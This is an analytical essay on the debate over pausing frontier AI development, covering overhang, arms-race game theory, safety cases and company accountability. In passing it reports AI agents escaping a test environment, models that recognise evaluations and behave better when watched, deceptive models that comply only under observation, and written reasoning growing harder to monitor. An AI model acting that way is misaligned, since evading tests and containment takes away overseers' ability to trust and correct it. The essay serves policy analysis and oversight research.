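Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He thought that learning to build one safely could easily take 30 years or more, and that people would not get a second try.

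He wanted a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no end date and no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters and track every graphics processor sold. They would also cap the compute allowed for any training run and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement started building a cluster, he wanted the members to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

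Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky clarified that he meant conventional attacks on a data centre, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He admitted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for going further. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

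His proposal is at least consistent with how long he expects safety research to take. If that research needs decades, the main question will still be open when a six-month pause ends. But a longer and wider halt is more open to objections about enforcement and permanence.

### What Belrose and her critics disagreed about

In September 2023 the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, hosted a debate on pausing AI development. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects the posts. Most participants already thought advanced AI could be very dangerous, so they argued more about whether a pause would help than about whether to worry.

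The post that drew the most comments was *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) by Nora Belrose, an AI researcher. Belrose put the burden of proof on people who want a moratorium, because societies don't pause most new technologies. This reverses the letter's rule, and when the evidence on both sides is weak, the choice of rule can by itself decide whether a pause is justified.

She argued that a global pause that did what its advocates wanted was unlikely ever to happen, and that if it did, the machinery to enforce it would be too dangerous. Most of her essay therefore concerned the kind of pause she considered realistic, in which a few Western countries restrict training while other countries carry on and chipmakers keep improving their products.

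### Compute overhang

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. Belrose calculated that at this rate, companies could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, companies could quickly train far stronger models. This stored-up potential is called a compute overhang.

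Belrose worried that AI capabilities would jump too quickly once a pause was lifted. Researchers normally find a fault in one model, fix it and apply the lesson to a slightly stronger one. A sudden jump gives them less time to do this, and they may face a system too capable to correct. She attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to such jumps. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubted that governments would stick to a careful schedule, especially with other countries catching up.

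AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that an overhang causes a jump only if the restriction ends suddenly (or companies get around it) and progress can catch up with where it would have been. A laboratory that resumes work might leap back to the old trend, or it might continue from where it stopped at its old rate, so that a year's pause delays it by a full year. AI Impacts expected the truth to lie somewhere between these two simple cases but did not know where.

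To see how much difference catching up can make, suppose a laboratory's research pace doubles every 12 months because its compute grows. The laboratory is 12 months away from some result, such as a model that can replace its programmers. It pauses for 12 months while its compute keeps growing, then resumes at twice the pace.

If the pace at which a laboratory can work is 1 today and doubles every year, even during a pause, then the pace after *t* years is 2^*t*. A result that is one year away without a pause requires work equal to the area under that curve over one year, which is (2 − 1)/ln 2. After a 12-month pause, the laboratory resumes at a pace of 2 and needs *s* more years, where 2(2^*s* − 1) = 1. That gives *s* = log₂ 1.5, or about 7 months. The result arrives after about 19 months instead of 12, a delay of only about 7 months.

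The delay depends heavily on how far off the result was:

| Result due without a pause (months) | Result arrives with a 12-month pause (months) | Delay (months) | Months of active research with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 19.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 27.9 | 3.9 | 15.9 |
| 36 | 38.0 | 2.0 | 26.0 |

So a pause just before a dangerous capability buys much more time than the same pause three years earlier.

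All these numbers are based on the assumptions that the pace rises in proportion to compute, that compute grows as fast during the pause as it would have otherwise, and that the research stops completely. In the 12-month case, if the pause also stopped compute from growing, the delay would be the full 12 months. If the pace grew at half its usual rate during the pause, the delay would be about 9 months. If a third of the research continued, the delay would fall to 5 months. A rule that let companies use their extra compute only gradually would lengthen the delay.

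The first assumption probably makes the overhang argument look stronger than it is. AI Impacts noted that a team handles a very large training run better if it did one a tenth of the size the year before, and a paused laboratory would miss that practice, along with the revenue, investment and AI research tools that each new model would have brought.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023, challenges the assumption that compute would grow just as fast during a pause. If companies can't train bigger models, they have less reason to buy chips, so chipmakers have less reason to expand factories and develop better designs. Fewer people enter the field too. A commenter replied with a much more alarming calculation. He supposed that three chip generations in three years would each bring a fourfold gain, or 64-fold in total. Equally large gains in algorithms and an eightfold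 rise in spending would bring the combined increase to about 32,000-fold. The hardware figure looks far too high for a general estimate, since Belrose's doubling time gives a factor of about 2.3 over three years.

Commenters argued more convincingly that a cap on the largest training runs would leave most other demand for chips intact. Companies would still need chips to serve existing models to customers, and researchers could still improve algorithms on smaller models. This suggests that a narrow pause like the one in the 2023 letter would create more overhang than a broad one that also covered chips and research, though the narrow pause would be easier to get.

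Later modelling supports the claim that AI development would speed up after a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory that pauses while compute grows passes the later milestones faster, so the pause delays the end of the period of rapid progress by less than its own length. The faster pace can even be an advantage, because the laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level. But it could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, which nobody has measured.

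An overhang therefore makes a pause less useful but does not by itself make it harmful. In the 12-month example, safety researchers gain 12 months with frozen models and lose 5 of the 12 months they would have had with improving ones. If faster progress is not itself dangerous, the pause still benefits them unless a month with frozen models is worth less than about two-fifths of a month with improving ones.

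### Safety research that needs strong models

Belrose thought a pause would do very little for safety research. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she believed developers could "already align pretty well". She treated the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020 as a natural experiment. Researchers had no general-purpose system to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. By her account, MIRI, the leading group of that era, had since admitted that its efforts failed. She credited progress to work on real language models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of human ratings of answers to turn unruly large models into helpful assistants.

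That history is suggestive, but a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4 and every weaker model to experiment on, much more than they had in 2019. They might have run out of useful work after six months or after ten years, and we can't tell which from Belrose's comparison.

Belrose was confident in alignment because of what she called the white box argument. Engineers can read and rewrite every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. She expected training, which adjusts every weight, to remove any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan wouldn't help the model score well.

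Critics in the comments replied that training rewards planning and acquiring knowledge, and that a model that learned to do those things well might also come to value power. They added that nobody could reliably tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in situations like those in its training. If they are right, GPT-4's good behavior was weak evidence of how a much stronger model would act.

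In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, which undermines the idea that alignment was nearly under control. But the escape also supports Belrose's case for studying stronger models, because researchers could not have seen that failure in GPT-4.

Many people who share her concern conclude that a pause should come later. AI Impacts expected time to be most valuable near the end, when researchers have the strongest models and best understand what they are dealing with. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. A late pause also loses less of its length to overhang, as the table above shows.

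Waiting for the right moment to pause works only if somebody can recognise that moment. Yudkowsky feared that a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing. A company that plans to stop just before its systems become dangerous needs to know how close they are to that point, and nobody in 2023 had a test for that.

### The careful stop and the careless go on

A voluntary pause binds only the developers who join it, and they are likely to be the more careful ones. If they stop and their rivals don't, a less careful company may build the first dangerous system. Belrose expected a legally required pause to have a similar effect. Illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad, the least cautious researchers would take remote jobs with foreign companies, and companies operating legally would find loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

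The 2023 letter anticipated the simplest version of this problem by asking all key actors to pause and governments to step in if they did not. The Future of Life Institute believed that company leaders might like to pause but felt unable to because of competition. A joint commitment would relieve that pressure. No such commitment followed, so nobody learned whether it would have held.

Grace questioned how much it helps for a careful company to win. If nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, the good intentions of the person who switches it on make little difference. A careful company's lead helps only if the company can use it to do safety research that its rivals would skip, or to influence everyone to slow down. In 2023 there was little evidence that any company could do this.

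A leading laboratory that pauses alone can use up its lead only once, and it has to know how large that lead is. AI Impacts noted that a laboratory that pauses loses its lead to the extent that progress resumes at the old rate, and regains it to the extent that the laboratory can catch up. An overhang would help it catch up, so a company that paused alone would lose less ground, although an overhang is bad for safety in other ways.

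### A rival country gains

Belrose considered a race between countries inevitable. She argued that advanced AI would be the most useful invention ever, so each government would gain by refusing to sign an agreement, or by signing and cheating. She cited the major powers' rush to build nuclear weapons and noted that public opinion in China was among the most optimistic about AI.

The Future of Life Institute replied that six months is too short for another country to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. The first point may well have been true in 2023, but it doesn't apply to a pause of several years.

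Grace examined the second part with a simple game. Two sides each own ten units of value. Building advanced AI costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has. If either side builds, there is a chance *p* that the AI destroys everything and both lose their ten units. One side's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **We build** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
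| **We hold back** | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is below 45%, the situation is an ordinary arms race, and building is better whatever the rival does. Above 90%, holding back is always better. Between 45% and 90%, each side does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each trusts the other to keep to it. Grace worked through the case where *p* is 50%, in which building alone loses one unit and holding back together loses nothing.

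She stressed that the numbers were invented. The result depends heavily on the loss assigned to extinction, which the game treats as no worse than defeat. The median researcher in surveys she cited put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, which leads to a race in this game. But if extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, mutual restraint becomes stable once *p* exceeds about 8%.

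However, making extinction a worse outcome in the game doesn't give either side a reason to stop alone. If the rival is building anyway, building is still the better choice up to a *p* of 90%, because a second builder adds no danger in the game. In a real race it probably adds some, because racing pushes both sides to take less care.

In a more detailed model, Grace let each side divide its effort between safety and speed, with half of any safety work also helping the rival. The rival put all its effort into speed. A misaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival was somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Even so, the other side's best strategy was to put all its effort into safety and lose the race, because making the rival's AI safer was worth more than beating it. The result depends on the rival using the safety research, which a hostile government might not do.

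How long a country can stop alone depends on its lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the United States could halt first if it had a large lead and use the time to negotiate a worldwide halt, but that with a small lead it would need China to stop at the same time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which assumes a follower six months behind, the leader can pause alone for about a year before the follower overtakes it.

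In the forum debate, some pause advocates described a national pause as a stopgap until there was an international one. Belrose replied that calling it a stopgap doesn't ensure that an international pause will follow, and that advocates had to defend what would happen if it didn't. This seems right, so a country that pauses first should decide in advance what it will do if its rivals haven't joined by the time its lead runs out.

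### A temporary halt becomes permanent

If a pause ends only when someone proves that advanced AI is safe, it may never end. A capable system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards, so no amount of good behaviour would prove it safe. A growing overhang also gives officials a reason to extend the pause, because each extra year makes the jump in capabilities at the end larger. Matthew Barnett, whose post on indefinite pauses Belrose recommended, treated an endless pause as a serious possibility in the forum debate.

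A temporary pause can lead to a permanent ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government suspended for three months a plan to extend the working lives of its nuclear plants, then decided to close them all. The pause on recombinant DNA research, by contrast, ended within a year. One difference is that German officials had to satisfy a public that had long opposed nuclear power, while the biologists mostly had to satisfy one another and their funders. An AI pause would be more like the German case. Belrose predicted that decisions about lifting it would turn into a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research.

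Grace found the fear of a permanent halt so strange that she suspected she was missing part of the argument. She expected delays to be finite by default. AI Impacts listed several ways a limit on training could suddenly end: it expires, a court strikes it down, a new government repeals it, or a rival's breakthrough frightens everyone into racing again.

The permanence objection and the overhang objection can't both be true of the same pause, because the sudden jump happens only if the pause ends. Opponents can still hold both if they think a pause will last either too long or not long enough. But they then need to explain how likely each outcome is, because the remedies conflict. A fixed end date protects against permanence but makes a sudden restart more likely. Lifting the pause gradually as conditions are met reduces the risk of a sudden restart, but the pause is then more likely to become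 permanent.

Yudkowsky saw a halt of several decades as the purpose of the policy. He and Barnett disagreed mainly about how likely catastrophe is without such a halt.

### Enforcement concentrates power

Belrose feared that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban on training advanced AI, against governments as well as companies, could become a permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself. She argued that a ban confined to some countries might instead lead to war, and cited Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes as an example of where this reasoning ends up.

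Her critics pointed to nuclear weapons. Governments control the materials and inspect one another's facilities. This system has failed several times, but it has not produced a world government. Training a frontier model in 2023 required large data centres full of specialised chips, which are also hard to hide.

The comparison weakens with time, because enriching uranium has remained difficult while training a model of a given capability takes less compute every year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, then a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten. Inspectors could monitor a site with 100,000 chips without bothering ordinary people. Stopping training on two chips would require monitoring small businesses and perhaps private homes, or suppressing the research that reduces the compute needed.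 The objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two but strong against one that lasts decades.

Leaving AI unrestricted may concentrate power as well. The signatories of the 2023 letter objected to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions that affect all of civilisation. Quintin Pope, another opponent of a pause in the forum debate, titled his post *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*. If he is right that AI centralizes power by default, pausing and not pausing both carry this risk, and a pause has to be judged by how much surveillance it needs and who controls it.

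### The benefits of AI arrive later

Advanced AI might cure diseases, slow ageing and make people much richer. A delay postpones these benefits, and some people will die who would otherwise have lived to receive them. Grace acknowledged that this is painful for anyone who hopes AI will arrive in time to save their own generation. Another version of the objection is that AI could protect humanity from other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer.

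The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have delayed few benefits, since people could have kept using existing models and building new products on them. Grace also thought that narrower medical systems, trained at the scale of the time, might deliver many of the health benefits without the dangers of a general superintelligence, though she noted that others disagreed.

A rough calculation shows how much a longer delay would have to reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then allow 60 million preventable deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Counting only people now living, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. In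 the earlier overhang example, a 12-month pause delays advanced AI by 7 months, which lowers the threshold to about 0.44 points.

Both thresholds are probably too high, because AI would not end all deaths at once, and most people who die in a given year are old and lose fewer years than the average person would in an extinction. Counting future generations would lower the thresholds much further. But a pause is justified only if it reduces the risk by at least the threshold amount. On these numbers, someone who puts the whole risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% should reject a year's delay, and so should someone who puts it at 20% but expects researchers to learn nothing during the year.

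## Seven questions to AI companies, and whether bad answers justify a halt

The companies that build frontier AI should know better than anyone how dangerous it is and how much researchers could learn during a delay. In September 2023, as the six months proposed in the pause letter ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Answers Now* (2023) gave journalists and policymakers seven questions to ask these companies. The institute wanted the companies to show that they understood their products and were taking steps to guarantee people's safety.

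It did not define a good answer or say what should follow from a bad one. The table below summarizes the questions and suggests how good, poor and missing answers would differ.

| Question | Good answer | Poor answer | Missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Could your systems destroy civilisation? | An estimate of the chance, with the reasoning behind it | "Possibly", with no estimate, or "no", with no argument | The company talks only about benefits |
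| 2. Do you fully understand how they work? | Staff predict how a model will act in new situations, and outsiders check the predictions | Staff explain a few chosen behaviours afterwards | The company publishes test scores and nothing about causes |
| 3. What would make you pause, and how would you do it? | A measurable trigger, a procedure, and an outsider who can enforce both | A promise that the company can rewrite when the trigger gets close | No trigger at all |
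| 4. Could people use them to kill and hurt others? | Trials of how much a model helps attackers, and safeguards that withstand independent attack | Safeguards that only the company has tested | No tests for dangerous uses |
| 5. Are you responsible and liable for harm? | The company accepts liability for stated harms and can pay for them | It expresses concern but puts all responsibility on users | It leaves the matter to the courts |
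| 6. Could we lose control, and what is your plan? | A list of ways control could fail, with evidence that a safeguard works against each | A research agenda with no measure of success | The company dismisses the idea without argument |
| 7. Is such powerful AI compatible with democracy? | Elected bodies can inspect and overrule the company's main decisions | The company consults the public, then decides alone | Nobody outside knows who decides |

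The right response to a bad answer depends on the question. If a company denies that it is liable, a legislature can make it liable. If it has no plan for pausing, its current model may still be safe, but nobody could count on the company to stop if the model turned out to be unsafe. The case for a halt rests mainly on the questions about catastrophe, understanding, misuse and loss of control, where a bad answer means the danger may be large or nobody knows how large it is.

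### From missing evidence to a halt

Even on those questions, getting from a bad answer to a halt takes several steps:

1. Developers say that their systems could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody should go ahead with something that dangerous without evidence that it is safe enough.
3. That evidence is missing.
4. Where the harm would be irreversible, missing evidence counts against going ahead.
5. A halt is available and does less harm than going on.

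Therefore, development should halt.

AI developers have publicly admitted the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Some people suspect that such warnings serve the companies' own interests. When Anthropic and OpenAI issued new ones in September 2026, ABC News asked what they had to gain (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, but Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who did not run any of these companies, also signed the 2023 statement.

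The demand for evidence is ordinary in other dangerous industries. Wasil and colleagues call their version of it affirmative safety: a developer must show regulators that each major risk stays below a limit that the regulators have set. As an illustration they suggest 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control. The bottom of Amodei's range is 10,000 times higher. (The comparison is loose, because Amodei was talking about AI in general and the limit would apply to one developer's activities.)

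In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies, and the best grade for existential safety was a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. But the institute relied mostly on public information and conceded that it had trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice, so companies may hold better evidence than they publish. Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI incidents for the evaluation group METR, doubts that this evidence would be good enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she wrote that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

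Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, argued in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024) that people can lift a pause at any time but can't undo the arrival of a superhuman intelligence. But someone can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any new technology, so the possibility alone can't be enough to stop one. The disaster must also be likely enough to worry about, and Amodei's 10% is far more useful for establishing that than a "yes" to the institute's first question. A halt isn't wholly reversible either, if people die because of the delay.

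The lack of a disaster so far doesn't make up for missing evidence of safety. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Earlier shuttles had flown safely with damaged seals, which gave NASA some comfort. Feynman replied that because nobody understood the damage, earlier safe flights didn't guarantee that the next one would be safe.

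If the first four premises are true, they give a strong reason against going ahead. They don't show that halting is better, so the argument also needs its last premise. A surgeon may be right to try an untested operation on a dying patient because leaving the patient alone is worse, even though the operation could kill the patient, nobody has evidence that it is safe, and death is irreversible. Opponents of a pause in the 2023 forum debate reasoned in much the same way, so those who also thought advanced AI very dangerous were not contradicting themselves.

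### When a delay pays

A simple calculation shows what that premise requires. Let *p*₀ be the chance of catastrophe without a delay and *p*₁ the chance after one, once researchers have used the time. Let *r* be the risk that the delay itself adds, for example by letting a rival take the lead. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe, *B* the benefit forgone per year of delay, and *T* the length of the delay in years.

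Going ahead has an expected loss of *p*₀ × *L*. Delaying has an expected loss of (*p*₁ + *r*) × *L*, plus *B* × *T* in lost benefits. So the delay pays if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁ − *r*) × *L* > *B* × *T*

Suppose a one-year delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% but adds 0.5 percentage points of risk in other ways. The net reduction is 0.5 percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile if *L* exceeds 200 × *B*, meaning that a catastrophe would be worse than losing 200 years of AI's benefits.

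| Assumption changed | Net reduction in risk | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 points | 200 × *B* |
| The delay adds no risk | 1 point | 100 × *B* |
| Research cuts the risk to 3% | 1.5 points | 67 × *B* |
| The same gain takes three years | 0.5 points | 600 × *B* |
| The delay adds 0.9 points | 0.1 points | 1,000 × *B* |
| The delay adds 1 point | None | No loss is large enough |

Extinction probably passes the 200-fold test easily if future generations count. If only people now alive count, and AI would end all deaths at once, as in the earlier calculation, the loss is only about 133 times the yearly benefit, so the delay fails the test. It would pass if AI prevented fewer than two-thirds of deaths, which seems safe to assume for the first year.

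The result is very sensitive to *r*, and nobody has measured any of the three probabilities. Two people who agree that the danger is about 5% can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks a pause adds 0.2 percentage points of risk and the other thinks it adds 2.

The inequality also shows that the argument from bad answers is incomplete. Bad answers are a reason to think that *p*₀ is high, but a temporary delay is worthwhile only if *p*₁ is lower, which means somebody has to find better answers during the delay. Someone who thinks the risk is high but expects researchers to learn nothing in a year should prefer a ban to a one-year pause, or look for another way to reduce the risk.

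### Drug trials and nuclear licences

In some industries, regulators already keep a product off the market when a safety question goes unanswered. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. US law at the time let a new drug go on the market after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the clock each time. She did so without any evidence that the drug caused birth defects. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which it caused in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States.

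Since Congress changed the law in 1962, nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The manufacturer must supply evidence that the drug is safe and controlled trials that show it works. If the manufacturer supplies nothing, the drug stays off the market. The FDA does approve drugs with serious known side effects if the benefits outweigh them.

Nuclear regulators also put the burden on the applicant, who needs permission to build and operate a reactor. Wasil and colleagues cite a US requirement that reactor designs keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Another limit caps the risk of death from reactor accidents at 0.1% of certain other risks the public faces. Engineers can estimate such numbers because they know roughly how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail.

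AI has no equivalent of those failure rates, so its regulators would be closer to Kelsey's position, judging a product mostly by trials. Drug trials start with a few volunteers and expand if nothing goes wrong. But an AI model, unlike a patient's liver, might behave better because it is in a trial. Wasil and colleagues point to evidence that models can sometimes recognise a test, and experts they cite expect more capable systems to be better at it. If a model behaves better when tested, a good trial result is weaker evidence of what it will do outside the trial.

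Drugs and AI also differ in a way that affects the premise that a halt does less harm. When the FDA refuses a drug, patients can use other drugs, competitors continue their research, and a foreign company that sells the refused drug abroad doesn't endanger Americans. A worldwide AI catastrophe would also reach people in countries that had refused the system. AI regulators, unlike drug regulators, therefore have to consider what other countries will do before they treat missing evidence as grounds for refusal.

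Strict approval rules also harm people, such as patients who die waiting for a good drug. These patients rarely know that a faster decision would have saved them, so they are harder to identify than patients whom a bad drug harms. An agency that mostly gets blamed for visible mistakes may become too cautious. Even so, in a 2023 poll that the Future of Life Institute cited, 55% of American respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs.

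### How safe is safe enough?

Some campaigners have come close to demanding perfect safety, which would make any pause permanent. Meindertsma wanted a pause until developers could build AI "provably safe", by which he meant a mathematical guarantee against very dangerous behaviour. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that an AI able to find flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and that even a flashlight isn't provably safe, because someone could use it as a club. Meindertsma conceded that he didn't know how to define provable safety and wasn't convinced anyone could build such a system. He hoped a group of experts would agree on a standard.

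Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, argued in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, however small, so solutions that merely make disaster less likely are worthless. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told him that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only good enough and not good enough. Leike seems right about that, and the argument for a halt needs only a standard that today's answers fail and better answers could meet. But Leike added that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops, which gives a company plenty of room to decide that it has met the standard.

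A safety case would make the bar more concrete. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into four groups:

- inability: the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe
- control: it might be capable, but outside safeguards would stop it
- trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but will behave well
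- deference: other AI systems, which people have good reason to believe, judge it to be safe

Developers can support the inability argument with ordinary tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with other researchers on a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The argument fails once a model has the dangerous ability, and the remaining arguments are much harder to support. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it is hard to make a safety case for general-purpose models, because their abilities interact and new ones can appear in use. So a developer's answers could get worse over time even if its safety research improves.

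### Loaded questions and partial judges

The institute's wording makes some of the seven questions hard to answer well. The first asks whether AI "could" destroy civilisation, which nobody can honestly rule out, so a "yes" doesn't distinguish one company from another. No developer fully understands its models, but people took aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The question about democracy assumes that AI will give individual agents "such terrifying power". A company would look reckless if it answered all seven candidly, but could avoid failing any of them by answering vaguely.

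The remedy is to set a test that a developer can visibly fail. Wasil and colleagues suggest such a test for understanding. Testers prepare perhaps 100 models that behave identically on a set of tasks. An unknown number are deceptive, following instructions only when they believe somebody is watching. The developer must identify the deceptive ones by examining the models' internal workings, and must succeed repeatedly in different settings. A developer that fails can't rely on good behaviour in tests to show that its own model is trustworthy.

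Someone still has to judge the answers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) advises developers not to deploy future systems until a safety case has passed internal review, so the company would judge its own case. The Future of Life Institute's index uses outside reviewers, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. Governments could build agencies with the expertise to check companies' claims, as they did for drugs and reactors, but that would take years, and officials would have pressures of their own.

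Cotra would rather reduce how much anyone has to trust the evaluators. They would publish their evidence and methods, so that outside scientists could draw their own conclusions and notice if a company had hired a friendly evaluator. Trade secrets would limit what they could publish, and some evidence about weapons is too dangerous to publish. Publishing the rest still seems the best available reply to the objection, because it works even when people disagree about which evaluators are biased.

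### Remedies short of a halt

In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute itself proposed rules milder than a general halt. Companies would register large concentrations of computing power and submit to audits. They would also need a licence to deploy a powerful system, which they would get only by proving the system was safe, secure and ethical. The licence would not restrict training or internal use.

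Testing is weaker still when development isn't refused by default. Under responsible scaling policies, companies promise to add safeguards or stop if tests reveal certain dangerous abilities. *Taking control* (2023) objects that this reverses the burden of proof, because development continues until somebody finds the danger. The developer benefits if poor tests find nothing.

Anthropic's own October 2026 proposal for a federal law would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). Under this proposal too, officials could not block a model merely because they lacked evidence that it was safe, which was Kelsey's reason for keeping thalidomide off the market.

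Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring any official to predict the danger. It suits harms to identifiable people, such as users whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt themselves. It works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all for one that leaves nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance would help with large but survivable disasters if insurers could price the risk.

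These remedies could probably deal with bad answers about liability and with many kinds of misuse. They are much less reassuring for loss of control, because they depend on tests that a capable model might recognise. That supports stricter conditions for the most capable systems. It doesn't by itself show that a general halt is the best condition, since a licence covering training as well as deployment would stop the same dangerous projects and let safer ones continue.

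### The answers in late 2026

By 2026 the leading companies readily agreed that their technology could be catastrophic, but they had become less definite about when they would stop. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents had shown that the question about losing control was no longer hypothetical. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 index completed the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply. Not answering a campaign group's survey is weak evidence of poor safety. All four of those companies had overall grades of D− or F, but so did Z.ai, which did answer.

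Answers on democracy remain poor. The reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Both findings concern power within the companies, before any elected body is involved. Brian Merchant, a technology writer, considers Anthropic's bill an attempt by the company to write its own laws. Mistral told Axios that it is risky for a handful of firms to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and offered open models as the check. Outsiders can inspect and adapt open models, but these are also released without a public vote.

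Those outside the companies may be less willing to take the risk. In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. (The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.)

Courts are now dealing with liability, as families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame partly on chatbots. One family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Military use raises a harder version of the question, because a company that can't find out what its product did is in a poor position to accept or deny responsibility. When asked about Claude's possible role in a US strike in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used. He maintained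 that the use stayed within Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

Companies have made measurable progress against misuse by outside attackers. Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October with an automated system. The claim is specific and could have turned out false, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

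The index's reviewers found a large gap in testing, as none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, so they measure much more directly whether the model makes an attack easier. Safeguards on public products are also weak evidence of what happens inside a company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

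Researchers understand far more about how models work than they did in 2023, but still fall short of the full understanding that the institute asked about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully and now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

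One reason for the hurry is that an easier method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, has been very informative but is getting less reliable. Jack Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

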